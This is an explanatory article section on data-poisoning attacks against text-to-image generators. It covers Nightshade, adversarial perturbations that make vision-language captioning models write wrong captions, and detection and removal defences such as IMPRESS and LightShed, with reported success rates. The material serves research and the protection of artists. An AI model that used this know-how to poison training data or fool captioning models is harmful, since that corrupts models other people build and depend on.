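Artists' own captions now matter less than they did for the first image generators. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) examined the documentation of 13 models. Developers had disclosed the source of the captions for ten of them. Among those ten, every model released since OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in 2023 used captions from a vision-language model, which takes a picture and writes a description of it.

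Publishing a picture of a statue with the caption "cat" no longer works, because the captioning model replaces the wrong caption with a correct one. Nightshade avoids this problem because its bird pictures are meant to have the caption "bird". However, the artist has to know the generator's encoder. Wu and colleagues, who include Shan, concede that poison made for one generator is likely to have little effect on others. The problem is smaller when several generators share an encoder. According to Ding and colleagues, the Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 models all share one, but the makers of SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, retrained theirs. An exploiter who waits may also have newer encoders to choose from.

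Wu and colleagues propose attacking the captioning model instead. They change a picture of a statue so that the captioning model extracts features resembling those of a cat picture and describes the statue as a cat. The generator then receives a wrongly captioned picture, whatever encoder it uses. Perturbations of size 16/255 fooled three public captioning models about 72% of the time on LAION-Aesthetic images and 91% of the time on a collection of detailed photographs.

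They then poisoned 25 words in each of four generators. A picture counts as a success if another model, CLIP, does not classify it as showing the requested concept. For comparison, the last column gives the result for unaltered pictures with deliberately wrong captions.

| Generator | Training | Images in total | Poisoned images per word | Success, altered pictures | Success, wrong captions only |
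|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Fine-tuned | 12,500 | 125 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | Fine-tuned | 12,500 | 125 | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | Fine-tuned | 12,500 | 125 | 99% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | From scratch | About 500,000 | 500 | 97% | – |

As few as 25 poisoned images per word raised Stable Diffusion 2.1's failure rate on this test above 60%. The clean model fails about 9% of the time, so the poison caused most of the failures.

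These conditions are quite favourable to the attacker. In the fine-tuning tests, the 25 words together account for 3,125 poisoned images, a quarter of the training set. The test with Stable Diffusion 1.5 is more convincing, since only 2.5% of its images were poisoned. Wu and colleagues also used only pictures that the captioning model had already captioned wrongly. At a success rate of 72%, an artist would need to publish about 174 pictures to get 125 wrong captions.

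This attack has another drawback for an artist who wants to keep her work out of a generator. Nightshade makes the encoder represent her picture as something else. In this attack, the encoder may still represent the statue much as she made it, and the generator learns from it under the wrong word.

### LightShed and other defences

Some defences exploit the mismatch Nightshade creates between a picture and its encoding. If the encoder turns a bird picture into numbers typical of a chandelier, decoding them should give something that no longer looks like the original. IMPRESS, a cleaning method from 2023, searches for a picture that stays close to the perturbed one but changes little when encoded and decoded. Martin and colleagues report that it partly removed perturbations like those of Glaze, a related Chicago tool meant to stop generators from copying an artist's style. They also cite a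 reply in which Shan and others argue that IMPRESS is less effective against carefully chosen settings and under realistic scraping conditions.

*LightShed* (2025) is a more serious problem for Nightshade. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues run the protection tools, which anyone can download, on their own pictures to generate as many examples of the perturbations as they need. They then train an autoencoder to output only an estimate of the perturbation, $\hat\delta$, whatever the picture shows.

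To decide whether a picture is protected, the program computes the entropy of this estimate:

$$H(\hat\delta)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k .$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of pixels with value $k$. For a clean picture, the estimate should be nearly blank. The entropy is 0 if all pixels in the estimate have the same value, and 2 if four values are equally common. The program flags a picture when the entropy is above a threshold, then subtracts the estimated perturbation to get $x-\hat\delta$.

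In Foerster's tests, LightShed identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and did not flag any clean ones. Even a much worse detector would greatly weaken the attack, because Nightshade depends on the share of a concept's pictures that are poisoned. If 1,000 of 2,000 bird pictures are poisoned and the exploiter deletes 90% of the poisoned ones, the poisoned share for "bird" falls from 50% to about 9%. LightShed also removes the perturbation, so the exploiter can keep the pictures and train on them. A single LightShed model can recognise several kinds of protection.

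Martin and colleagues attribute the ease of detecting Glaze and Nightshade perturbations to their structure, which follows the content of the picture and is far more regular than random noise. Applying one tool after the other made the perturbations easier to detect, so an artist who uses both for extra safety may be less safe. Martin and colleagues suggest trying perturbations that are less regular and vary more across the picture. But random changes mostly cancel out in the encoder, so making a perturbation harder to detect could also make it weaker.

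If poison gets through, the exploiter can still go back to a copy of the model saved before the attack. Ding and colleagues concluded that this is the practical solution, having found that traditional defences could neither prevent implosion nor efficiently repair an imploded model. The exploiter would lose the money spent on a training run but would still have a working generator.

### What the artist gains if the defences work

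LightShed's researchers say in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that the tools offer "only a false sense of protection". Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use Nightshade still risk having their work used for training without their consent. But her group doesn't want artists to give up on such tools. On the LightShed project page, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of the researchers, describes the work as a chance to develop attacks and defences together. The group shares its code only on request, for research.

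The Chicago lab argues for continuing mainly on grounds of cost. Wu and colleagues accept that defences can stop their attack on captioning models. Simple changes to the pictures disrupt most of the perturbations, although an attacker can adapt to them. DiffPure, a stronger cleaning method, works but leads to worse captions. They expect attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, making training on scraped pictures more expensive and lowering the quality of the data. If that makes companies more willing to pay for pictures, artists benefit even though each perturbation eventually fails.

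This argument depends on the defences staying expensive. LightShed needs training only once, after which checking a picture takes little more than a pass through an autoencoder. Companies already run every picture through a much larger captioning model, so the extra cost is probably small. Artists' best hope may be to change the perturbations on their new pictures often enough that companies have to keep retraining their detectors.

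### Laboratory models and deployed ones

Glaze and Nightshade have together been downloaded over 8.8 million times, according to the LightShed project page. This suggests that many artists want protection, but it doesn't show how many poisoned images ended up in training sets or how they affected the models trained on them.

None of these studies shows that Nightshade has changed the output of a deployed image generator. Ding's and Wu's groups started from public models or trained their own, and they chose the training data, so they knew exactly how much of it was poisoned. Wu and colleagues came closest to testing a commercial system when they attacked captioning models on Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure without access to the models' internal workings. They succeeded more than 73% of the time, and the wrong captions then poisoned generators in the lab. This shows that a company's captioning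 software can be made to produce wrong captions, but not that any company has trained a generator on them. Zhang and colleagues likewise find little evidence for protective perturbations in general outside controlled benchmarks.

Evidence from deployed models would also be hard to collect. A generator can draw a bad bird for many reasons, and outsiders usually don't know which pictures it trained on or whether the company filtered them first. If poisoned art ruined a model, the company would most likely notice before release and go back to an older copy, so the public might never see the failure. A more practical test would be to publish poisoned pictures for an invented word, wait for new generators to train on them, and prompt those generators with that word.
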